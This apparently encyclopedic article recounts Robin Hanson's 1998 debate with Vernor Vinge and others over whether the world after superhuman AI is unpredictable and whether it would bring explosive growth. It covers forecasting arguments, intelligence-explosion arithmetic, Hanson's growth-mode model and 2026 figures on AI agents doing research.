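# Robin Hanson's reply to Vernor Vinge on predicting the world after superhuman AI

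## Vinge's singularity and the 1998 discussion of it

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation, by technology, of minds more intelligent than any human. Its best-known version comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In 1993 Vinge argued that such minds would probably exist by 2030, that runaway progress would follow, and that humans could not predict what came after. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited a group of scientists, philosophers and novelists to discuss the idea publicly, and contributed a dissent. Hanson accepted that strange new minds were coming, but doubted that they would be incomprehensible or that their arrival alone would cause explosive growth.

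### The 1993 essay

Vinge first published the idea of the singularity in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave the full statement a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent in their own right. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain directly.

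All of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence except the biological one depend heavily on better computer hardware, which had improved very steadily for decades. He based his forecast largely on that trend. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

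Vinge drew on I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, for what happens next. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

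Good's argument doesn't determine how long each round of redesign takes or how much better each new machine is, so Vinge needed a separate reason to expect rapid change. He drew it from a comparison with animals. Animals can solve problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only test of a variation is whether it survives. Humans can test variations in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wrote about what the world might look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards.

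The comparison between animals and humans shows that a new way of testing ideas can speed up progress enormously. But it is only one case, and the step from animals to humans involved language and culture as well as quicker simulation, so it is little help in estimating the effect of speed alone.

Vinge also separated two kinds of superhuman mind, a distinction that matters for Hanson's later writing. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He noted that most speculation used the weak model, but he believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong one. Strongly superhuman minds might communicate through channels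 far wider than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem. Vinge thought that such a world would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which depend on minds being separate and unchanging.

The essay describes the "opaque wall" as something that writers of "hard" science fiction had run into when they tried to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to set their most fantastic futures millions of years away. Now, Vinge wrote, careful extrapolation led them to the unknowable in the near future, and even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to belong on the far side of the wall. This is good evidence that novelists found the period beyond the wall hard to write about, but weaker evidence that nobody can predict anything about it, since a novel needs characters and daily life and a forecast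 may not. Vinge offered little other evidence. He said he could only point to analogies for the state of the world just after the event, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

Two other parts of Vinge's essay bear on economics. Vinge listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached, including automation that takes over higher and higher-level jobs until "true" technological unemployment arrives. He also described what would happen if he was wrong, perhaps because single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed and machines would stay hopelessly short of the brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the growing complexity of their own design work, hardware would stop improving, and the world would enter a golden age that was also the end of progress. The essay therefore describes a runaway and a plateau, but not a future in which growth simply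 continues or steps up to a new, faster steady rate. Much of Hanson's work is about those omitted possibilities.

### What the word means

In replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge explained "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and something more complicated has to replace it. The name is awkward because many readers know it from mathematics as a point where some quantity becomes infinite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) repeated that a regularity breaks down at a singularity and that nothing need become infinite.

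Vinge uses "singularity" to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which humans find progress much harder, or impossible, to foresee. The strong form of the unknowability claim is that humans cannot understand or predict the world that follows. In the 1998 replies, Vinge put forward a milder form, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". A person can accept the milder form and still write at length about that period.

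### How the discussion worked

Hanson came to economics late, after years of artificial intelligence research at Lockheed and NASA. He received a doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997 and held a health policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley in 1998. Futurists already knew him for "idea futures", a proposal to settle scientific disputes better by letting people bet on them.

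He was also a regular among the Extropians. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who championed "extropy", the opposite of entropy, and wanted to use technology to go beyond the limits of biology. Their Extropy Institute ran an email list and published the magazine *Extropy* and its web successor, *Extropy Online*. The institute's president, the philosopher Max More, wrote in a message headed *Re: Nextropians* that the list began in 1991 or 1992. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists Bostrom, Drexler, Minsky and Yudkowsky among the notable members, so a debate there reached many of the people then thinking about machine intelligence.

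Conversations about the singularity were common on the list and elsewhere. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that they ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. His remedy was to fix everyone's attention on one author. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, in up to 1,500 words each, as Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list on 17 August. Thirteen did so:

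- the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick
- the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More
- the physicist Michael Nielsen
- Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all writers on future technology
- Hanson himself

I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. The economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong did not contribute either, which left Hanson as the only professional economist in the group.

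Vinge answered the comments one by one, and on 6 September a two-week open debate began on the Extropians list. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, explained that Vinge and the commentators would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line, and that readers could nominate good posts for publication in *Extropy Online*. Vinge had warned that he might be slow or brief because term was starting. Hanson was both editor and participant, and he tried to keep the roles separate. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, began by announcing that he was wearing his "participant hat".

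The plan only partly worked. By 11 September, Hanson was telling the list that many people preferred to discuss and defend their own versions of the singularity.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom had seen this problem coming. Nick Bostrom, in *Singularity and Predictability*, one of the thirteen comments, pointed out that the word stood for at least three different things, and gave each a label:

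- **Verticality**: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability**: beyond some point nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of the definition. If development became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted the result quite well, one could say either that the singularity had not happened or that it had happened but differed from Vinge's description. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

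Bostrom's comment mainly attacked Unpredictability. This is a very strong claim, because it rules out any possible knowledge of the later world, not only present knowledge. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome, since they could not tell which actions lead there. Bostrom also made some predictions himself. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. And if its makers made no serious mistake, a superintelligence would share their values, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world it built. Each prediction rests on an assumption that can be disputed, but disputing it also involves reasoning about the world after the singularity.

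Vinge replied that he regarded Verticality, or very fast change, as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. This makes Superintelligence the core of his concept and Verticality a separate forecast. Sandberg still used Bostrom's three groups in 2009 to sort the main meanings of "singularity", after finding nine in the literature for *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He placed Vinge under the "prediction horizon".

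Hanson accepted much of what Vinge said about new minds. He expected that within a century there would probably be a wider variety of minds, including humans who had moved into computers, sped themselves up and begun to modify themselves. He allowed that this might make the future somewhat harder to predict. He also expected spurts of economic growth from the easiest modifications and from the end of biological limits on how fast "human" workers can reproduce. But he rejected the inference from smarter minds to ever-faster progress, and the idea of an opaque wall that hides the future.

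### Hanson's terms and the order of his writings

Vinge wrote of change "in the blink of an eye" without saying what was to be measured. Hanson's measure was an economist's. World product is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at a steady rate of growth. If the yearly growth rate is $g$, the doubling time in years is

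$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)},$$

which for slow growth is close to 70 divided by the rate in percent. At 4 percent a year, world product doubles in a little under eighteen years. The shortcut fails when growth is fast: at 100 percent a year it gives 0.7 years, and the right answer is one. Doubling times let Hanson compare a forecast about superhuman minds with the record of farming or industry.

The technology Hanson studied most closely was brain emulation, a computer simulation that behaves as a particular human brain would. Futurists of the 1990s called the result an "upload"; Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em". Emulation is not among the four routes in Vinge's essay. An emulation that runs faster than the original brain is a case of weak superhumanity, which Vinge considered a poorer guide than strong superhumanity. Hanson's detailed predictions are therefore mostly about the kind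 of mind for which the unknowability claim is least plausible, and how far they apply to stranger minds is a separate question.

His comment on Vinge is a short piece in the middle of a longer series. In particular, his argument from past economic transitions is not in it. The comment does mention that growth may have been speeding up for millennia, and sends the reader to a paper from earlier that summer, but Hanson developed the argument in papers that ran alongside the discussion. Hanson, in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, summarises the three earliest items in this sequence:

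- **1994**: "If Uploads Come First", in *Extropy*, asks what follows if emulation arrives before human-level artificial intelligence. Hanson's answer is rapid copying, falling wages and rising total wealth.
- **1995**: "Lilliputian Uploads", also in *Extropy*, imagines emulations with bodies a few millimetres high that think several hundred times faster than people.
- **June 1998**: "Is a singularity just around the corner?", in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, asks what a technology would have to do to cause explosive economic growth.
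- **August and September 1998**: the comment on Vinge, then the open debate.
- **1998**: "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", a working paper, puts machines that can do human jobs into a standard growth model.
- **2000**, in the version that later writers usually cite: "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" contains the argument from past transitions in full.
- **2008**: "Economics of the Singularity", in *IEEE Spectrum*, presents the growth argument and the economics of machine workers to general readers.
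- **2016**: *The Age of Em*, a book-length description of a society of emulations.

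## Hanson's objections to Vinge on predictability and speed

Hanson objected separately to the claim that the world after superhuman AI is unknowable and to the idea of runaway progress. Either could be true without the other, since a slow change could still be incomprehensible and a very fast one could go much as an economist expected.

### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds with goldfish facing humans. The comparison implies that all minds fall on a single scale, and that no mind can understand one much higher up. Hanson thought this ignored most of what scientists know about minds. In his view, a mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish seem to lack abstract thought, so they understand a stupid human no better than a clever one.

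Hanson drew on theories of language, logic and computation, which distinguish sharply between narrow and general systems. A general system can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge number of results. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or pass it on. Computers in 1998 had general abilities but few useful skills. Humans have both, along with fairly mature sciences of mind, so Hanson expected them to understand a good deal about many possible minds, including more capable ones. The best account of the new minds might need new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop or learn them. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in just a few years. Groups of people also already manage systems that no single member fully understands.

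Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, noted that insects perceive vastly more than viroids, which are infectious scraps of RNA. He found it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could exceed humans by a similar margin. Damien Sullivan replied with an analogy to Turing-complete programming languages, which can express any computation that a computer can perform, so no later language can do more. He thought it no more presumptuous to believe that human thought had reached a similar limit.

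This supports Hanson only on what is possible in principle, because Turing-completeness doesn't account for time. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, but at one step a second, following one second's work by a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about 32 years. Someone might therefore understand what a superhuman mind is like and why it works, yet be unable to predict what it will do next week. Hanson's argument is good for his claim about the general nature of other minds, but it doesn't by itself produce forecasts.

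Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, accepted the unflattering comparison but replaced the goldfish with insects. Insects probably understand nothing, he argued, so the fair test is whether the crude model of the world in their behaviour still works around humans, and often it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal and flies off, which is the right response to someone with a net. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among humans. Finney concluded that people might predict simple things about posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought. He suggested Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution as a possible example.

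However, the butterfly can avoid the hand but has no response to a farmer who sprays the field, and the spraying may affect the number of butterflies far more. Predicting wages after superhuman AI looks more like predicting the spraying.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's answer to the goldfish analogy, only an intuition based partly on comparisons with distributed computer systems. When he imagined such systems scaled up until single processes had human power, the idea of a lasting self began to look very odd to him. But over the previous five or ten years, a "more level-headed view", similar to Hanson's, had also come to seem increasingly plausible to him. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but an enormous unconscious organisation underneath would supply it with extraordinarily good intuitions. Vinge thought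 people could imagine this fairly well, since most of what happens in a human mind is probably unconscious too.

### Forecasting 2098

In July 1998, before the open debate began, Hanson tried to get Leitl to state the unknowability claim precisely. Leitl doubted that anyone "who goes on two legs" could speculate sensibly about the world after the singularity. Hanson asked whether his own forecasts about 2098 would be, on average, no more accurate than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Leitl essentially agreed, saying that if 2098 falls after the singularity, a forecaster can safely exclude only what breaks the laws of physics.

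Hanson replied that forecasters only need to put a higher probability on what turns out to be the right answer, and don't need to safely exclude any outcome. He listed six quantities to forecast for the ancestor's descendants in 2098, including their number, median mass, median age at death and most common religion. If a rational person in 1998 would assign different probabilities from the ancestor's, the later forecast should be better. This holds even when the later forecast is more spread out, because it may give a significant probability to an outcome that the ancestor nearly ruled out.

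An invented example shows how the scoring works. A forecaster in 1898 gives a probability of 0.1 percent to a median lifespan above 150 years in 2098. A forecaster in 1998 gives it 10 percent. One standard score is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the gap between two forecasters comes out in bits. If the long lifespans arrive, the later forecaster wins by

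$$\log_2\frac{0.10}{0.001}\approx 6.6\ \text{bits}.$$

If they don't, the later forecaster loses by $\log_2(0.999/0.90)$, about 0.15 bits. The later forecast does better on average if the true chance is above about 2.2 percent.

However, each forecaster expects to outscore the other. If 10 percent is right, the later one scores about half a bit higher on average; if 0.1 percent is right, the earlier one scores about 0.14 bits higher. So disagreement alone doesn't make the later forecast better. Hanson's argument also requires the later forecaster to know what the earlier one knew, and more, and to reason well from it. That seems a safe assumption when comparing 1998 with 1898.

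Leitl answered the six questions one by one, in a spirit he called dadaist. He said the number of descendants could be anything from zero to something absurdly high, and that death and religion might no longer mean anything. He also said that people would certainly have molecular circuitry by then, but retracted this when he noticed it was a forecast. He granted that Hanson would do better than the ancestor, but said that "the distinction is not practical."

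Dan Clemmensen, who sided with Leitl, also conceded that people could rule out more than they could in 1898, because physics had improved. But he argued that better physics didn't help in choosing among the futures that physics allows. He imagined a superintelligence that happened to admire Mark Twain and built the future Twain had described. Twain's forecast would then be correct, though for the wrong reason.

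Leitl and Clemmensen were right that the later forecaster's advantage is of little use. In the lifespan example, the whole gain could come from admitting that almost anything might happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 1898 forecaster gives 98 percent to wages staying within a factor of ten of their current level, 1 percent to higher wages and 1 percent to lower ones, while the 1998 forecaster gives a third to each. The later forecaster gains about five bits whether wages soar or collapse, but nobody could use that forecast to decide whether to save more, retrain or buy land. To help with those decisions, an economist has to say which way wages will go, or at least what would push them up or down. Hanson's argument refutes the claim that nothing at all can be known, but it does not provide this harder kind of forecast.

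### Why one date should matter

Leitl also objected that most past predictions now look ludicrous, and thought it dangerous to trust forecasts across decades of dramatic growth because they create an illusion of sensible planning. Hanson answered that this has nothing to do with a singularity, since predicting year $B$ from year $A$ gets harder as the gap grows, whatever the two years are. He wanted an argument for the much stronger claim Leitl seemed to be making, that there is a special date $S$ and that any prediction across it is harder still.

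Leitl's reply to Hanson was closer to a definition than an argument. Leitl held that people who pass through the singularity emerge as gods, that gods are incomprehensible, and that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson pointed out that there is a wide range between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. If gods are incomprehensible by definition, someone has to show that such beings will exist.

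Hanson also argued that there is no special date beyond which people know nothing. He said that people knew more about 2098 in 1998 than in 1898 and would probably know more again in ten years, so he saw insight improving gradually. He thought experts on banking already knew things relevant to banking after the singularity. Leitl replied that there might be no banking, in which case an ecologist who studies food webs would be a better guide, though still an unreliable one.

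The step-by-step argument varies the forecaster's own year $A$, when it should vary the target year $B$. It shows that knowledge grows smoothly as $A$ advances, but accuracy could still drop sharply when $B$ passes $S$. There is some reason to expect such a drop, because forecasters constantly rely on being the same kind of creature as the people they study and can ask themselves what they would do in the same position. That method fails with very different minds, although physics and the theory of natural selection still apply. Prediction could therefore become abruptly harder at $S$ without becoming impossible, which is roughly Vinge's mild claim.

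### One agent or many

Bostrom's prediction from economic rationality also depended on competition among several independent agents, and he suspected that there might not be several. If rivals can undercut anyone who wastes resources, an economist can use costs and prices to explain much of what the survivors do without knowing what they want. A single agent with no rivals can waste whatever it likes, so a forecaster would have to know its goals, and even that might not be enough. Bostrom noted that if the goal were to maximize pleasure, it could be very hard to work out what the universe would look like.

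Clemmensen found the same gap in a paper Hanson had offered the list, which made mathematical predictions about behaviour after the singularity. Clemmensen praised the reasoning but noted that it assumed there would be more than one superintelligence and that they would want to expand. A superintelligence might instead conclude that all such minds will want to merge, and a lone superintelligence would probably have no use for banking. Hanson's economics depends on there being many competing minds, but his answer to the goldfish comparison gives no reason to expect them.

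### Why smarter minds need not mean faster growth

Hanson suggested that people who expect an intelligence explosion often picture a single engineer repeatedly making itself 1 percent smarter. The engineer gets quicker with each success, while the task stays equally hard. If the first improvement takes a month, the next takes $1/1.01$ months, the one after that $1/1.01^2$, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 101 months, so in this picture intelligence becomes infinite in under nine years.

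If each improvement is 1 percent harder than the last, every step always takes a month, and intelligence grows at a steady 13 percent or so a year. If each step is 2 percent harder, progress slows down. An explosion requires difficulty to rise more slowly than ability.

Hanson thought that further improvements usually get harder as fast as the people making them get more capable, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually brings less benefit. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Chip designers had better and better computers to work with, yet Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years or so, had not sped up, because their task had also become harder.

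Most of these cases lack the feedback that worried Good and Vinge. A student who learns how to learn, for example, does not redesign their own brain. Yudkowsky objected on the list that history perhaps showed faster growth in culture or population, but not intelligence that enhanced itself. Hanson thought history did suggest that growth rates might rise again, but this was still far from "AI gods in a few weeks".

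Chip design is the best of Hanson's examples because the product helps to design its successor. Yudkowsky later came to a similar view. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he considered how Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks, and guessed that the doubling time would move from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen or seventeen. Computing power was not the engineers' bottleneck. But his guess covers computers used as tools. If the computer is the engineer, a faster one also speeds up the thinking.

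Hanson next argued from economics that being smarter, or having a faster clock, cuts the time that certain calculations take, which makes some kinds of production cheaper and raises world product once. If faster minds raised world product by half in an economy growing at 4 percent a year, the world would gain about ten years of growth and then continue growing at 4 percent. This argument is right for a single improvement in ordinary production. It is weaker if the faster calculations are research, because faster research can lead to further improvements, and the question is then again whether improvements are getting harder to make. Hanson accepted that growth may speed up as the world economy gets larger, a subject of his June 1998 paper, but he saw no reason for such an old process to exceed the historical trend.

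In the open debate, Hanson restated Vinge's argument as the claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and compared it with history. He said that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that growth had hardly changed over the past century even though computers had become vastly faster.

Finney answered that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total brainpower to matter, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. The reply is fair because an input can double many times without visible effect while its share is tiny. Hanson conceded that this was a plausible way to think about growth and calculated that it would lead to a world economy that doubled perhaps every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario. That is still growth of about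 41 percent a year, roughly ten times the 4 percent in the example above, so the two sides disagreed more about the word "singularity" than about how strange the economy might become.

### Recursive Moore's law

Hanson called one passage by Yudkowsky the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once computers are as capable as people, which Yudkowsky put at around 2035 on the old trend, they can do the research themselves. They need two years for the first doubling. The next also takes two years of their own experience, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

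$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=4\ \text{years},$$

at which point computing power is infinite.

Hanson asked whose computing power was supposed to determine the pace of hardware improvement. If it was all of humanity's, he objected that the population had grown for ages before there was any computer hardware to improve, and had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. If it was only the computing power devoted to hardware research, the doubling time should have shortened as more people joined the field. He didn't think it had shortened in proportion, though he asked the list for figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

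The rebuttal works against the argument from total brainpower but less well against the argument from speed, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate, unlike a team whose members each think faster. Max More raised a stronger objection to the speed version in a comment on Vinge, arguing that very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Suppose building and testing take six months of each original two-year cycle, and faster thinking does not shorten them. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, but never less than six months. The growth of computing power approaches four times its original rate, but computing power never reaches infinity.

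Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He had no justification for letting the doublings continue for ever, but he considered the scenario pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought. He still held to his conclusion without the arithmetic. With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. Because this estimate rested on his confidence in his own abilities, other people had no way to check it.

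Yudkowsky later put the issue in terms much closer to Hanson's. In *New report*, he identified the key question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it invests its gains in improving itself. The engineer who becomes 1 percent smarter each month is a simple example of this.

Vinge himself described a way for the loop to stall. In a scenario where nobody ever builds a human-level machine, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would bring only steady progress in what they can do. He did not claim that this was true, but when he ranked the possible outcomes in September, he put a failure to manage software complexity second, behind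 a very sudden singularity.

### AI research in 2026

When Hanson pointed out that better computers had not sped up chip design, computers were tools that human researchers used. AI systems now do a good deal of AI research themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents in October completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. The results varied by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

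A simple bound on the speedup assumes that agents instantly finish 46 percent of a fixed list of equally long research tasks and people do the rest at the old pace. The list then takes 54 percent of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.85 times as fast. At 23 percent, it went 1.3 times as fast. At 99 percent, it would go a hundred times as fast, so a runaway depends heavily on the last few tasks that still need people. The bound leaves out work that nobody would have attempted without agents, and there is plenty of that. In September, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human one. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warned against reading this as research at three times the speed, because the figure counts the hours that agents run and not what they discover.

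The loop that Yudkowsky described therefore exists in part, and agents' share of the work doubled in seven months. This weakens Hanson's appeal to the history of chip design, which came from a period when the loop still depended on human designers. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the task figures show how much of the work agents can do, but not whether AI is getting harder to improve faster than the agents are getting better. They also don't yet cover the growth of world product, which was Hanson's measure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the acceleration seriously enough to want the industry to slow down.

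### How the 1998 debate ended

Vinge and Hanson moved closer together on predictability. In his replies to the comments, Vinge called the mild form of the unknowability claim "still very credible" and said his intuition still supported the strong form. He also said he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that such speculation was a matter of life and death if the transition was slow. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable".

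The remaining issue was timing, which Hanson now called central. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge suggested that this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and he supported this with his analogy to how humans had outpaced natural selection. Yudkowsky told Hanson that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model.

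On 16 September Vinge again reduced his position to the plausibility of superhuman intelligence and the mild claim, leaving out how fast the change would come. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and said he had been mistaken to think Vinge's concept was specific enough for a focused discussion. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would happen.

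Vinge did not give up the strong claim that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman AI. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to believe it. To explain why, he gave the example of a goldfish, which could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon.

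## Growth modes and the forecast of a new economic transition

Hanson doubted that smarter minds alone would make the economy explode. He had already considered what would in his June 1998 paper "Is a singularity just around the corner?", which uses "singularity" to mean a period of extremely fast growth, with no superhuman mind required. He started with investors, who prefer to consume now rather than later and who want a higher return before they will save more if they expect to be richer. Hanson thought evolution had largely fixed these preferences, so technology mainly changes which projects they can invest in.

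When a technology makes a few projects enormously profitable, rivals race to start them as soon as they promise an ordinary return, because investors rarely hold long-term rights to a project. This race uses up the extra profit. Growth therefore depends on the return on the worst project that anyone still funds. A technology brings explosive growth only if it greatly raises that return, and to do so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital. Nearly free electricity, for example, would make little difference at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery.

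The appendix turns this into a formula. Let $p$ be the rate at which people discount the future, $n$ the growth rate of population, and $\sigma$ the savings rate divided by the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. Consumption per person then grows at

$$g=\frac{\sigma p-n}{1-\sigma}.$$

(The appendix prints a numerator equivalent to $\sigma(p-n)$, but the numerator used here follows from the appendix's own equations and reproduces its table.) For 1995, Hanson used a discount rate of 3 percent, population growth of 1.4 percent and a $\sigma$ of 0.68, which gives growth of 2 percent a year. With $\sigma$ at 0.9, growth would be 13 percent, and it becomes infinite as $\sigma$ reaches 1. Hanson estimated that $\sigma$ rose from 0.13 in 1750 to 0.50 in 1905, a trend that reaches 1 around 2150. He called this outcome possible but not obvious. The 1750 figure came from two countries,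 and the result also requires that investments benefit other people on balance and that population growth doesn't double.

On 5 June 1998, in a post to the Extropians list titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) described economic history as a sequence of growth modes and suggested that a faster one might begin within 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. This date was much earlier than the paper's because the paper had extended a slow trend in saving, whereas the post assumed that growth speeds up in jumps. By March 2000 he was bolder, telling the list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century, with the economy doubling in weeks. Three weeks later he called this a "fantastic and radical prediction", though perhaps worth studying.

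### Fitting two million years of growth

Hanson gives the full argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he was still revising in May 2000. He took his data from Brad DeLong, who had estimated world product from world population, using the fact that most people in history lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Only those two of the series' 54 points are older than 10,000 BC.

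His first model is a sum of exponentials, quantities that each grow at their own steady rate. Each faster term starts smaller but eventually outgrows the slower ones, so the total passes from one growth rate to the next. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious period of history and is there because a plain sum cannot change growth rate slowly enough to follow the industrial revolution.

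Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode $x$ with a new mode $y$:

$$C=(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}.$$

When $a=1$, this is the sum. When $a$ is large, $C$ is close to the larger of the two, so growth switches suddenly from the old rate to the new one. Hanson interpreted this as the new mode substituting for the old. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the change is gradual. The growth rate of $C$ is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by $x^a$ and $y^a$. Once the new mode is ten times as large as the old, its growth rate has 99.6 percent of the weight if $a=2.4$, Hanson's estimate for farming, but only 55 percent if $a=0.094$, his estimate for industry.

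| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

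Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, which fits a sharp transition. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming, which fits a slow transition. On these estimates, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to get from 10 to 90 percent of the way from hunting to farming. The same part of the industrial transition takes about 430 years and was half complete in 2020. This is why the table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years even though the economy of 2000 doubled in about 15.

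Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7 percent, while the best hyperbolic curve has an error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is uneven because Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three. There is also little evidence for the hunting mode, which is essentially a line through the two oldest data points and the start of the farming data. The geneticists who supplied those two points said only that their evidence could not reject exponential growth.

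### From 6.3 years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that two regularities persist: each new mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, and world product grows by a similar factor before the next mode takes over. In the table, the doubling time halves between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each transition. Starting from 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, the next doubling time would be between

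$$\frac{329}{2^{7.9}}\approx 1.4\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{329}{2^{7.2}}\approx 2.2\ \text{weeks}.$$

With unrounded inputs, Hanson got 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, one for each past speed-up. He illustrated the slowest case with a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

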